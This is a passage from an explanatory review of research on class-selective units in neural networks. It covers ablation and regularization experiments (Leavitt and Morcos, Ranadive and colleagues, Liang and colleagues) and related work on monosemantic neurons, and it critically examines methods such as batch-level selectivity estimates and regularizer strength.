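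The more strongly a class activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it tended to lose without them. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57. Removing only the 1% of units in each layer that were most selective for faces gave a similar relation.

These interventions were large, however. More than a third of the units in the network's first fully connected layer were selective for one of the four categories, and each experiment removed a category's units from every layer at once. The results show that groups of similarly tuned units have different functions, but they provide little evidence about how much any one unit matters.

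*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar contrast for facial expressions in a network trained to recognize objects. Removing emotion-selective units reduced the network's performance at recognizing emotions by up to 80%, with the largest effects in deeper layers, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, removed the category-selective units from artificial networks and used the remaining units to predict how face, body and scene regions of the human brain respond to pictures. The predictions didn't depend on the selective units. This doesn't contradict the lesion experiments, because predicting brain activity is a different task from recognizing objects, and because Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted a new model to the remaining units. A fixed classifier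 can fail without its face units even if its other units contain enough information about faces for a new classifier to use.

### Recent work on other kinds of model

Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on transformers, which process an input as a sequence of pieces instead of sliding filters over it. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) tested CLIP-ViT, a transformer that matches images with text, by removing circuits, which are sets of connected nodes that together represent a visual concept. Accuracy fell by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points when the same number of random nodes were removed. Because the method selects whole circuits, this result doesn't show whether individual class-selective units matter.

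Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, searched an audio transformer trained on unlabelled recordings for neurons that were active for only a few classes of sound. The model had 36,864 neurons. Removing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both emotions in recorded speech but changed accuracy on other emotions little. Removing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

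Their result for music was less straightforward. They removed 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, two genres the model had classified perfectly, and they highlight an improvement on country and pop. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had misclassified some songs because it relied too heavily on these neurons. If they are right, removing units tuned to some classes helped the model recognize others, but they tested only one set of neurons for each task.

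In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) studied three models that take an image and text together and answer in words. They asked the models questions in English about pictures from 25 cultures. They used half of the questions to find neurons that were active mainly for one culture, switched off the top 1%, and measured accuracy on the other half. They compared several ways of choosing the neurons, including one based on entropy, which favours neurons that are active for only a few cultures. Their own method uses the difference between how often a neuron is active for its top culture and for the runner-up.

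The two criteria can conflict sharply, and the margin can also conflict with the class selectivity index. For example, a neuron might be active 30% of the time for one culture, 29% for a second and 1% for each of the other 23. Its margin is only one percentage point, but an index calculated from these frequencies would be 0.87, because the index compares the top culture with the average of all the others.

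The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the culture for which the researchers chose the neurons and on the other cultures.

| Model | How the neurons were chosen | Same culture | Other cultures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Margin | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| Pangea-7B | Margin | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| Pangea-7B | Entropy | −0.74 | −0.37 |
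| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Margin | −1.39 | −0.63 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 |

Switching off the neurons that the margin method selected for a culture mostly hurt Qwen's and Pangea's performance on questions about that culture. Switching off random neurons in Qwen made little difference (−0.19 points). The culture-specific effect was much weaker in LLaVA, and it nearly disappeared in Qwen when the entropy method selected the neurons. Testing Qwen with the entropy method alone could therefore have suggested that it has no culture-specific neurons. Switching off the entropy-selected neurons in LLaVA did the most damage of all, but it hurt every culture about equally, so these neurons are probably necessary for answering questions in general.

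## What happens when training suppresses or increases selectivity?

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on its selective units, but not whether a network could learn to classify just as well without forming any. Testing that requires changing what the network learns. Leavitt and Morcos (preprint 2020, ICLR 2021) did this by including class selectivity in the training objective.

### Selectivity as part of the loss

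Training an image classifier usually means minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted a second term, the selectivity regularizer:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c\log\hat{y}_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, *ŷ* is the predicted probability, and μ_SI is the network's mean class selectivity index. The experimenter chooses α, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. A negative α makes selectivity add to the loss, so training lowers selectivity, while a positive α makes training raise it.

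The mean is an average of averages, first over the units of each layer and then over the layers:

$$\mu_{SI}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l}SI_u$$

where *L* is the number of layers and *U* the number of units in a layer. If a layer of 64 units has a mean index of 0.1 and a layer of 512 units has a mean of 0.4, the result is 0.25. Averaging all 576 units together would give 0.37, because late layers have more units.

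At α = −1, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, about as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 50% to 57%. At α = −30, an index of 0.35 adds 10.5 to the loss, whereas assigning equal probability to each of 200 classes adds only 5.3. A network would then have a lower loss with no selectivity and uniform guesses than with its usual selectivity and perfect answers. Poor accuracy at such extreme settings is therefore weak evidence about whether classification needs selectivity.

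### Suppressing selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, and trained ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each value of α. The accuracies are for test images.

| Network | Mean selectivity index | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---|
| ResNet18, α = 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
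| ResNet18, α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| ResNet18, α = −3 | 0.12 | no significant change from α = 0 |
| ResNet20, α = 0 | 0.22 | baseline |
| ResNet20, index 2.5 times lower | about 0.09 | no change |
| ResNet20, index 20 times lower | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, α = 0 | 0.35 | baseline |
| VGG16, index 5 times lower | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, index 10 times lower | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

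In ResNet18, every setting from −0.1 to −2.5 significantly improved accuracy. Beyond −3.5, where the mean index was 0.10, accuracy fell increasingly far below the baseline. The deeper ResNet50 also gained about 1 point on Tiny ImageNet, though with only five networks per setting.

If selectivity harms generalization, as the 2018 ablations had suggested, suppressing it should raise accuracy. If networks need selectivity, accuracy should fall, and if it is a by-product, accuracy should stay the same. Accuracy improved in the ResNets trained on Tiny ImageNet, stayed the same in ResNet20 under moderate suppression, and fell slightly in VGG16 even at the weakest setting. The word "harmful" in the paper's title therefore describes only some of the results. In all the networks, though, training could reduce the mean selectivity index by a factor of at least three with an accuracy loss of about one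 percentage point or less.

Selectivity seems to matter more near the output. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the regularizer only to the first three layers, suppressing selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. Suppressing it only in the last three layers lowered ResNet20's accuracy and raised ResNet18's by less than half a percentage point at best, a gain that disappeared by α = −0.4. This fits the idea that useful early units respond to features that many classes share.

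### Increasing selectivity

Raising selectivity did more harm than lowering it. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly at the smallest positive α tested, 0.1, and had dropped to about 25% by α = 5. At |α| = 2, networks trained for low selectivity were about 6 points more accurate than those trained for high selectivity. Accuracy fell even faster in ResNet20, and VGG16 also got worse at α = 0.1. The results at 0.1 are more informative because such a small term is unlikely to outweigh the classification loss.

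The regularizer might have damaged the networks in some way unrelated to selectivity, and Leavitt and Morcos tested several possibilities:

- Many units in ResNet20 died. Leaky ReLUs prevented this but restored little of the lost accuracy, and ResNet18 had hardly any dead units except at extreme settings.
- A unit can get a high index by staying silent for most images. But at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already fallen, most units were still active for at least 80% of images.
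- The regularizer might lock each unit into whichever class it happened to prefer at the start of training. In fact, nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once. Phasing the regularizer in over the first five passes through the data reduced the damage only slightly.

Increasing selectivity in the last three layers also lowered accuracy, immediately and in both ResNets. The researchers had thought it might help there, since the output layer just above has to be class-selective.

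### Did the selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the regularizer by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, without losing information. Suppose there are four classes, A to D, and four units that each respond to one class, so that each has an index of 1. Training might replace them with units for "A or B", "A or C", "A or D" and "any class". The first three have an index of 0.5 and the last has an index of 0, so the mean falls from 1 to 0.375. The next layer can still easily recover a signal for class A alone by adding the first three responses and subtracting the fourth.

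Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. One check used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which takes two layers' responses to the same images and finds the weighted sums of units that correlate best between them. From these correlations they calculated a distance, which is zero if one layer is just a rotated version of the other. Two networks trained with different random starting points are never exactly alike, so they needed a baseline:

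1. For a given negative α, measure the distance between every pair of the 20 regularized networks (190 pairs).
2. Measure the distance between each regularized network and each of the 20 ordinary ones (400 pairs).
3. Compare the two averages. If the regularizer only rotates the selectivity away from single units, they should be about the same.

The distance to ordinary networks was significantly larger than the baseline for every α except −0.1 in ResNet18, and for every α in ResNet20. It also grew as the regularizer got stronger. The regularizer therefore did more than rotate the layers. But CCA compares everything in a layer's responses, so the result doesn't show that the difference was in selectivity. The baseline also leaves out the distances between pairs of ordinary networks. If ordinary networks differ more from one another than regularized networks do, some of the extra distance would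 appear anyway.

The other check measured selectivity directly. For each layer, an optimization procedure searched for the set of weighted sums with the highest mean selectivity index. The weight vectors had to be at right angles to each other, because otherwise the procedure would have chosen the most selective one repeatedly. Leavitt and Morcos found the weights using validation images and calculated the index on test images. They call the result an upper bound on the selectivity that weighted sums could recover, although this kind of search may miss the true maximum.

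This bound was always higher than the units' own selectivity, but it fell as the regularizer got stronger. If the selectivity had simply moved, the search should have recovered it.

In the final two convolutional layers of both ResNets, though, the bound was about the same at every strength. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to the layers being so close to the output. The result seems almost unavoidable, because a ResNet averages each of its last feature maps and calculates the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. An accurate network must therefore have directions in its last layer that distinguish the classes, even if individual units barely do. Selectivity in these final layers is better described as distributed across units than as suppressed.

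### Could a steady background lower the index?

Adding a constant to a unit's responses lowers its selectivity index without changing the information it carries. The ResNets could do this easily because batch normalization gives each unit an adjustable shift just before the ReLU. The next batch normalization step subtracts the average again, so the constant need not disturb later layers.

Two of the paper's measurements rule out added constants as the whole explanation. Adding a constant would leave precision unchanged, yet precision fell along with the index. The search for selective directions subtracts each direction's minimum response before calculating the index, so added constants alone cannot explain why the bound fell. Mutual information, which also ignores constants, changed consistently with the regularizer in ResNet18.

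A shift before the ReLU is harder to rule out. Suppose two images give a unit's feature map the values (4, −4) and (0, 0). The ReLU turns these into (4, 0) and (0, 0), with averages of 2 and 0, so the unit's average response distinguishes the images. If the network first raises every value by 4, the maps become (8, 0) and (4, 4), which both average 4. A measure based on the average can then no longer distinguish the images, although the next convolutional layer still can, because it receives the value at each position.

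The selectivity index uses the average over each unit's feature map, and the search for selective directions also uses one number per unit and image. A network could therefore keep class information in the spatial pattern of each map while every measure based on averages showed a loss. CCA would also show a difference, because shifting values past the ReLU's cut-off is not a rotation. The last convolutional layer is the only exception, because the classifier takes that layer's averages as input, and it is one of the two layers where the search still found as much selectivity as before. It is unclear how much class information the networks kept in these patterns, and measuring selectivity at single positions of the map would help to settle this.

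Leavitt and Morcos also ran an experiment in which adding a constant would have gained the network nothing. They replaced the index in the loss with *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory that divides the difference between the two means by the spread of the responses:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{max}+\sigma^2_{-max}\right)}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the unit's responses to its top class or to the others. A constant changes neither the difference nor the variances. Raising *d′* again damaged accuracy quickly and lowering it did much less harm, which supports the claim that networks can manage with less selective units. But ResNet18 no longer improved. The 2-point gain may therefore have come from something that the index penalizes and *d′* doesn't, such as a low background level of activity. The comparison isn't exact, because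 the two measures have different scales and the same α can be a stronger penalty with one than with the other.

### What can one batch measure with 200 classes?

The results in the table use an index calculated from the whole test set, but during training Leavitt and Morcos had to recalculate it for each batch of images. ResNet18's batches contained 4,096 images, or about 20 per class. ResNet50's contained 1,400, or an average of 7 per class, and roughly one in six of those batches would have been missing at least one of the 200 classes.

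With so few images per class, a unit with no preference will appear to have one. If the standard deviation of a unit's responses is half their mean, regardless of class, averages over 20 images will have a standard deviation of about 11% of the mean. The highest of 200 such averages will typically be about 30% above the mean of the rest. This gives an index of about 0.13 for a unit whose true index is zero.

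A network can therefore lower the index measured in a batch by making its units respond more evenly to all images, whether or not the variation is related to class, so the regularizer partly penalizes variability in general. The problem is smaller on CIFAR-10, where a batch of 256 gives about 26 images for each of the ten classes. The same invented unit would have an index of about 0.08.

This effect also applies to the test set. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so under the same assumptions an unselective unit would score about 0.09. ResNet18's mean index was 0.12 at α = −3 and 0.10 at α = −3.5. Much of the remaining index may have been due to chance, in which case the regularizer removed more class selectivity than a threefold reduction suggests.

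### Is the gain more than ordinary regularization?

Many additions to a loss function reduce overfitting and improve accuracy a little, so a gain of 2 points alone isn't evidence about selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos tried many values of α while keeping the other training settings fixed, including a weight decay of 0.0001, and compared the results with networks that had no selectivity regularizer. A stronger comparison would have tuned weight decay, dropout or another standard method with equal care and then tested whether suppressing selectivity still helped.

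The baseline networks were also trained only briefly. With 90,000 training images in batches of 4,096, ResNet18 updated its weights only about 2,000 times in 90 passes through the data. The regularizer's gain was 2 points in ResNet18, 1 point in ResNet50, which made about 5,800 updates, and nothing in the CIFAR-10 networks, which made about 35,000. Perhaps the regularizer mainly compensates for a short training run. But the networks with more updates also differed in architecture or dataset, and the regularizer doesn't seem to have made learning faster. Ordinary ResNet18 networks took about 35 passes to reach 95% of their best accuracy, while some networks with α between −2 and 1 took as many as 51.

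The difference between negative and positive α is harder to attribute to regularization in general, since both add a term of the same size to the loss. This difference fits the view that these networks already have about as much selectivity as they can use. The evidence that they would perform better with less selectivity comes from one dataset and one form of the penalty.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient?

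Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is "neither sufficient nor strictly necessary" for good performance. The evidence that it isn't necessary is strongest for moderate reductions. ResNet20 reached its usual accuracy with a mean selectivity index of 0.09 instead of 0.22, a reduction of more than half.

The near-zero results are harder to interpret, though they look more impressive. An index of 0.01 means that a unit's average response to its top class is only 2% higher than its average response to the rest. An ordinary distributed representation would have higher indices, since even a unit that responds equally to nine of ten classes and not at all to the tenth scores 0.06. To get most units down to 0.01, a network needs either a large steady background response or feature maps whose averages carry almost no information about the class. Either way, the index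 is then a poor guide to what the units contribute.

A low mean can also hide highly selective units. The mean is about 0.12 if a tenth of the units have an index of 0.9 and the rest have 0.03. Lowering the index by a given amount improves the training objective equally for any unit in a layer, so training can keep selectivity where it matters most to the network's performance and remove it elsewhere. Leavitt and Morcos report overall accuracy, so their experiment doesn't rule out that some classes depend on a few selective units, as Zhou and colleagues found in trained networks.

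"Sufficient" is an odd standard because a unit can have a selectivity index of 1 and still miss most images of its class. The experiment supports the narrower claim that raising the mean index above its usual level makes these networks worse. Other ways of making units more selective may give different results.

### Training each filter for a few classes

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, wanted more selective units because these are easier to interpret. Earlier methods had assigned every class a fixed and equal share of the filters. Liang and colleagues let training decide which filters serve which classes, and they did this only in the last convolutional layer:

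1. Give every pair of filter and class a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Each filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, and a penalty keeps the total low, so most filters end up closed to most classes.
2. In some passes through the training data, look up each image's correct class and multiply every feature map by the corresponding gate. The network has to classify the image using only the filters that are open to its class.
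3. In the other passes, train without gates. This matters because the pattern of open gates gives away the correct answer.
4. Test the network without gates.

They compared the results with those from standard training of the same networks. For PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs, they used six animal classes and started from networks already trained on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Standard training | With gates |
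|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.84% |
| ResNet152, PASCAL VOC | 84.47% | 85.18% |

Accuracy fell by about 2 points on ImageNet and rose slightly on the two smaller tasks. The rises may well be noise, because each accuracy is a single figure with no measure of variation. Even so, accuracy did not decline rapidly, as it did when Leavitt and Morcos raised selectivity in their networks' last three layers.

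Liang and colleagues measured selectivity using mutual information rather than the class selectivity index. For each filter, they calculated the mutual information between its average activation and membership of each class, took the highest value, and then averaged these values over filters. On CIFAR-10, the gates raised this score from 0.11 to 0.16. A filter that was on for every image of one class and for nothing else would score about 0.33, so the average rose from about a third of the maximum to about half.

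The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. The gates affect one layer, similar classes can share filters, and the ungated passes let the network recover any lost accuracy. The selectivity regularizer acts throughout training and rewards a high ratio of means, regardless of how it arises. A network can apparently have more class-specific filters near its output with little loss of accuracy if training also requires those filters to be sufficient for recognizing the class. Measuring the selectivity index in Liang and colleagues' networks would show how far the results disagree.

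### Inhibiting or encouraging monosemantic neurons

In more recent related work, *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes inhibiting monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, unlike polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated ones. The idea came from experiments on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Switching off neurons that respond to French text raised the loss on French considerably in smaller models but less in larger ones. The researchers took this as a hint that larger models perform better partly because they rely less on monosemantic neurons. Redundancy could also explain the smaller effect, because a larger model may have more neurons that respond to French.

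That proposal applied to fine-tuning models with at most 88 million parameters. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) extends it to the initial training of models about 30 times larger. It uses a Monosemanticity Score that can track neurons during training without a specially labelled dataset. The score is not a class selectivity index, which could not be applied to language models because they have no fixed list of image classes.

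*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) recommends the opposite, encouraging monosemanticity. The researchers trained language models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Adding a penalty on correlations between features made activations more diverse and improved results on three datasets. The researchers also found no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size, which weakens the argument for inhibiting it. But they tested only Llama models and used low correlation between features as a stand-in for monosemanticity. Two units can be uncorrelated even if each responds to many unrelated things, so the result is more direct evidence about decorrelation than about monosemantic neurons.

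*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) trained simple image classifiers on features from networks trained without class labels, and compared the original, polysemantic features with more monosemantic versions. One version came from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as features of which only a few are active at a time. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 66.8% with the original features and 66.2% with the sparse ones. When 90% of the labels used to train the classifier were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with the original features and 45.9% with the sparse ones.

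The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. The two kinds of feature were almost equal with correct labels (54.5% and 54.4%), but the sparse ones did better when 90% of the labels were wrong (39.1% compared with 35.7%). More monosemantic features therefore helped when the labels were unreliable and made little difference otherwise. The comparison doesn't measure class selectivity, since several classes can share a monosemantic feature.

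## Why do networks learn selective units if trained networks can do without them?

Leavitt and Morcos considerably lowered selectivity in image classifiers without making them much less accurate. Yet ordinary training, which doesn't explicitly reward selectivity in hidden units, produced selective units in every network they tried. They left the question of why for later work in *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks*, a 2020 Facebook AI post about these experiments.

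In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues measured selectivity throughout training instead of only at the end. They propose that selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from the start of training, when the network needed them. They have good evidence that selectivity peaks early in training, but weaker evidence that the network needs this peak.

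### Selectivity peaks in the first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). After its initial layers, a ResNet-50 has four modules, numbered 4 to 7, each with several blocks of layers. Each block has 256 output units in module 4 and 2,048 in module 7. After every epoch, the researchers calculated the class selectivity index of these units on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

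They expected selectivity to rise quickly and then level off, as accuracy does. It roughly did so in module 7, but in modules 4, 5 and 6 it jumped during the first epoch, fell over the next three to five, and then slowly settled. The final index was about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. An index of 0.7 means a unit responds five to six times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average, while 0.25 means less than twice as strongly.

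To time the jump more precisely, they saved a network after every 1,000 batches of 128 images. Selectivity had risen in all four modules after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the first epoch, and it peaked within the first few thousand batches.

The smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34 ended up with similar levels of selectivity in each module, but only modules 6 and 7 showed the early rise. Ranadive and colleagues suggest this is because these networks have fewer layers and far fewer units per layer (64 in module 4, for example).

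A steady background response lowers the index, so part of the peak could come from a drop in background activity rather than from larger differences between classes. Tracking mutual information over the same epochs would help distinguish these two causes.

### Removing selective units early and late in training

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the network relied on selective units during the peak. At different epochs, they removed more and more of one module's units, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Because a network is much less accurate after one epoch than after 90, they rescaled accuracy to run from 0 to 100 at every epoch. They then compared the areas under the accuracy curves, where a smaller area means more damage.

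In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective units first did more damage in the early epochs than later. The effect was strongest in module 6 and less clear in module 5. Removing units at random did about the same damage throughout training.

In all three modules, however, removing units at random did more damage at every epoch than removing the most selective units first. Removing the selective units also did more damage early in training than later.

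The change over time may also reflect the ranking more than the selective units themselves. If most units have a similarly high index during the peak, small and partly accidental differences decide which ones the experimenter removes first. The order is then close to random, so removing units in that order should do about as much damage as random removal. This would produce the observed pattern even if selective units were no more important than other units early on.

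In module 7, however, removing the most selective units first did more damage than random removal throughout training, including in the finished network. Module 7 feeds the classifier, so a unit there that responds mainly to one class is directly useful. The 2018 ablations found no such relation in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but they compared units by removing them one at a time, and redundancy can hide the importance of a single unit. The claim that trained networks can do without their selective units therefore applies better to the early and middle layers than to the last ones.

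### Suppressing the peak

To test whether the network needs the peak to learn, Ranadive and colleagues used the selectivity regularizer from the earlier suppression experiments and varied the epoch at which they switched it on, with epoch 0 being the untrained network. They set α to −20 and regularized only modules 4, 5 and 6, because they already knew that selectivity matters in module 7.

| When the regularizer was on | Effect on accuracy |
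|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Clearly lower, with no full recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to that of an ordinary network |
| Only for the first four epochs | Lower at first, then recovered by about epoch 20 |

Starting from epoch 0 lowered accuracy on both the training and validation images, so the network had trouble learning, not just generalizing. Most of these runs lasted 20 epochs instead of the usual 90, and the main comparison used five networks per condition.

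The timing of suppression mattered more when the regularizer was stronger. At α = −1, it made little difference whether suppression began at epoch 0, at epoch 5 or not at all. At −5, networks suppressed from the start did worse than those suppressed from epoch 5, and at −10 and −20 they did much worse. ResNet18 and ResNet34 showed the same contrast at −20. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the explanation, because modules 4 and 5 of those networks have no early peak to suppress. Either suppressing the peak in module 6 is enough to cause the harm, or some of the harm has another cause.

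Because suppressing selectivity early in training was harmful, Ranadive and colleagues also tried increasing it. Setting α to +10 or +20 in modules 4 to 6 for the first four epochs brought the selectivity index close to 1 and greatly reduced accuracy. Milder settings of +1 and +5 in all four modules also reduced accuracy, even when applied for only one epoch. The researchers conclude that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity on its own.

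### Does the network need the peak?

Ranadive and colleagues describe early selectivity as critical to successful training. They compare their finding with work by Achille and colleagues, who corrupted the training data early on and found that the network's final performance never recovered. But networks that spent their first four epochs under the selectivity regularizer did recover, which makes the claim hard to accept in its strongest form. Selectivity might have peaked late in those networks, once the regularizer was off, and plotting it after epoch 4 would show whether it did.

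The timing may not be specific to selectivity either. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) lists several other important changes that researchers have found in the first iterations or epochs, including the emergence of small subnetworks that can be trained on their own. Golatkar and colleagues found that some ordinary kinds of regularization had little effect when started after the early phase. A penalty on selectivity might follow the same pattern for reasons unrelated to selectivity.

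At α = −20, as at the extreme settings in the earlier experiments, the penalty can also outweigh the classification loss. A mean selectivity index of 0.35 adds 7.0 to the loss, while giving all 1,000 classes the same probability produces a classification loss of 6.9. After an epoch of ordinary training, a network has useful features and may be able to adapt them to the penalty, perhaps by keeping information in spatial patterns that the index does not measure.

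Measuring the index in single batches is also a bigger problem here than in the earlier experiments. If Ranadive and colleagues used their usual batches of 256 images, each batch contained only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, and nearly 200 of those had a single image. The "highest class mean" would then usually be a unit's response to one image.

The hypothetical unit with no class preference that scored about 0.13 in ResNet18's batches would score about 0.4 in these batches. The regularizer would therefore penalize the unit for responding differently to different images, and a unit that can't do that is of little use to the network.

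A good control would be a penalty of similar strength on how much each unit's response varies between images, regardless of class. If this penalty did as much harm when applied from epoch 0 and as little when applied from epoch 1, the experiment would no longer be evidence about class selectivity in particular.

To look for one way that suppressing selectivity might interfere with learning, Ranadive and colleagues counted how often networks predicted each class on the validation set, which has 50 images per class. In the first few epochs, the five most frequently predicted classes made up a larger share of predictions in networks with suppressed or increased selectivity than in ordinary networks. The researchers suggest that a network without selective units has difficulty learning and overfits to a few classes. But slow learning from any cause could equally produce this imbalance, and the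 comparison used only two networks per condition.

### The shortcut hypothesis

Ranadive and colleagues propose an explanation for why units in an early layer prefer particular classes, even though the final decision comes many layers later. They start from the idea that a network is almost linear at the beginning of training. In a fully linear network, extra layers add no power, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum of the pixels. Later layers therefore can't build complex features out of simple ones, and the network can learn only crude patterns, such as that images with a lot of blue are more likely to show certain classes.

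Any layer, including an early one, can pick up a signal like this. Residual networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so a class signal from module 4 can reach module 7 with little change. On this account, all the layers become class-selective together, and the later layers reuse class signals from the earlier ones. As the network becomes less linear, its later layers learn better ways to recognize classes, and the early layers lose most of their selectivity.

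The evidence for this comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers respond to the same set of images. In its common linear form, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where *X* and *Y* hold the responses of the two layers, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. The symbol ‖·‖ with a subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each layer has only one unit, it equals the square of the correlation between them.

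In six networks, the similarity between module 4 and each later module, as well as the final fully connected layer, was high during the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. After the fall, module 4 was most similar to module 5, less similar to module 6 and least similar to module 7, as one would expect. The timing matches the peak in selectivity fairly well.

But two layers can be similar without being linear. If module 7 copies the output of module 4, their CKA is 1, however non-linear module 4 is. A linear network can also have dissimilar layers. If a layer has ten uncorrelated units with equal variance and the next layer passes on only one of them, the step is linear but the CKA is only 0.32.

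High similarity also doesn't show that the layers share information about classes, since both might respond mainly to brightness. And because CKA is the same in both directions, it can't show that later layers use what earlier layers have learned.

Skip connections could produce some of the similarity by themselves. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that the layers of vision transformers change in sync during training, and attributes this to the strong effect of their skip connections. The layers of ResNets were less in sync. Skip connections can't be the whole explanation for ResNet-50 because they are present throughout training, whereas the similarity disappears after a few epochs.

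Researchers could test the hypothesis by training a similar network without skip connections and checking whether the early layers still show a peak. They could also block the class signal from module 4 during the first epoch and measure how much selectivity module 7 loses. Ranadive and colleagues present the shortcut idea as speculation and say the mechanism is still unknown.

Robinson (2025) found that artificial units resembling specialized neurons in the brain can emerge in layers without non-linear activation functions, depending on how the network is trained. This gives some support to the idea that specialized units don't require non-linear layers, but the support is indirect because resemblance to brain responses is a different measure from class selectivity.

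### Why did suppression help in the earlier experiments?

Leavitt and Morcos applied their regularizer throughout training, and ResNet18 improved by about 2 points on Tiny ImageNet. Ranadive and colleagues found that suppressing selectivity from the start was harmful. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the two studies used different regularizer strengths.

| | Leavitt and Morcos, ResNet18 | Ranadive and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
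|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Layers suppressed | All hidden layers | Modules 4 to 6 only |
| Images per batch | 4,096 | 256 |
| α = −1 from the start | About 2 points better | Little difference |
| Stronger suppression from the start | Worse than baseline beyond α = −3.5 | Worse at −5, much worse at −10 and −20 |

In both networks, suppressing selectivity did harm only when the suppression was strong. At α = −1, ResNet18 still had a mean selectivity index of 0.22, so the regularizer left a good deal of selectivity in place.

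The values of α aren't directly comparable because both papers average the index over layers, so each layer gets a larger share of the penalty when fewer layers are included. Modules 4 to 6 of a ResNet-50 contain 13 blocks, so α = −20 comes to about 1.5 per block. ResNet18 has 17 hidden layers in this calculation, so α = −3.5 comes to about 0.2 per layer. The main experiment on ImageNet therefore penalized each layer roughly seven times as strongly as the setting beyond which ResNet18's performance began to fall. At α = −1, the penalty per layer was about the same in both networks.

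Ranadive and colleagues' networks tolerated α = −20 when suppression began at epoch 5, whereas Leavitt and Morcos had seen significant damage beyond about −1 to −5, depending on the network and dataset. Ranadive and colleagues take this as evidence that timing matters. But some of the tolerance must come from not suppressing selectivity in module 7, which they say allowed them to use larger values without destroying accuracy. It is fairer to compare their own networks with each other, because those differed only in when suppression began.

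The gain at α = −1 did not appear on ImageNet, for reasons that remain unexplained. If the gain on Tiny ImageNet came mostly from reducing overfitting, a smaller effect on ImageNet would be unsurprising, since ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and Tiny ImageNet only 90,000. Exempting module 7 might also have contributed. The larger network alone is a less likely reason, because Leavitt and Morcos saw a gain of about 1 point with a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet.

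Leavitt and Morcos had also tried phasing the regularizer in over the first five epochs, and suppression still improved ResNet18 and did little harm to ResNet20. This may not test whether the early phase matters. With batches of 4,096 images, five epochs of Tiny ImageNet are only about 110 weight updates, while the rise in selectivity on ImageNet took up to 2,000, so the phasing-in may well have ended before any similar peak could develop.

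A result from ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos suppressed selectivity almost to zero in all the network's hidden layers from the start of training, and accuracy fell by only about 2 points. The network evidently learned most of what it needed without an early peak in selectivity. Perhaps ten classes are easy enough to learn without shortcuts, or perhaps the peak is important only in networks trained on large datasets. Running the timed experiment on CIFAR-10 would take little compute and would help decide between these explanations.

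### Later work on how selectivity develops

No independent group appears to have repeated the timed suppression experiment. Its evidence comes from three residual networks on one dataset, and two of the researchers who ran it had developed the regularizer.

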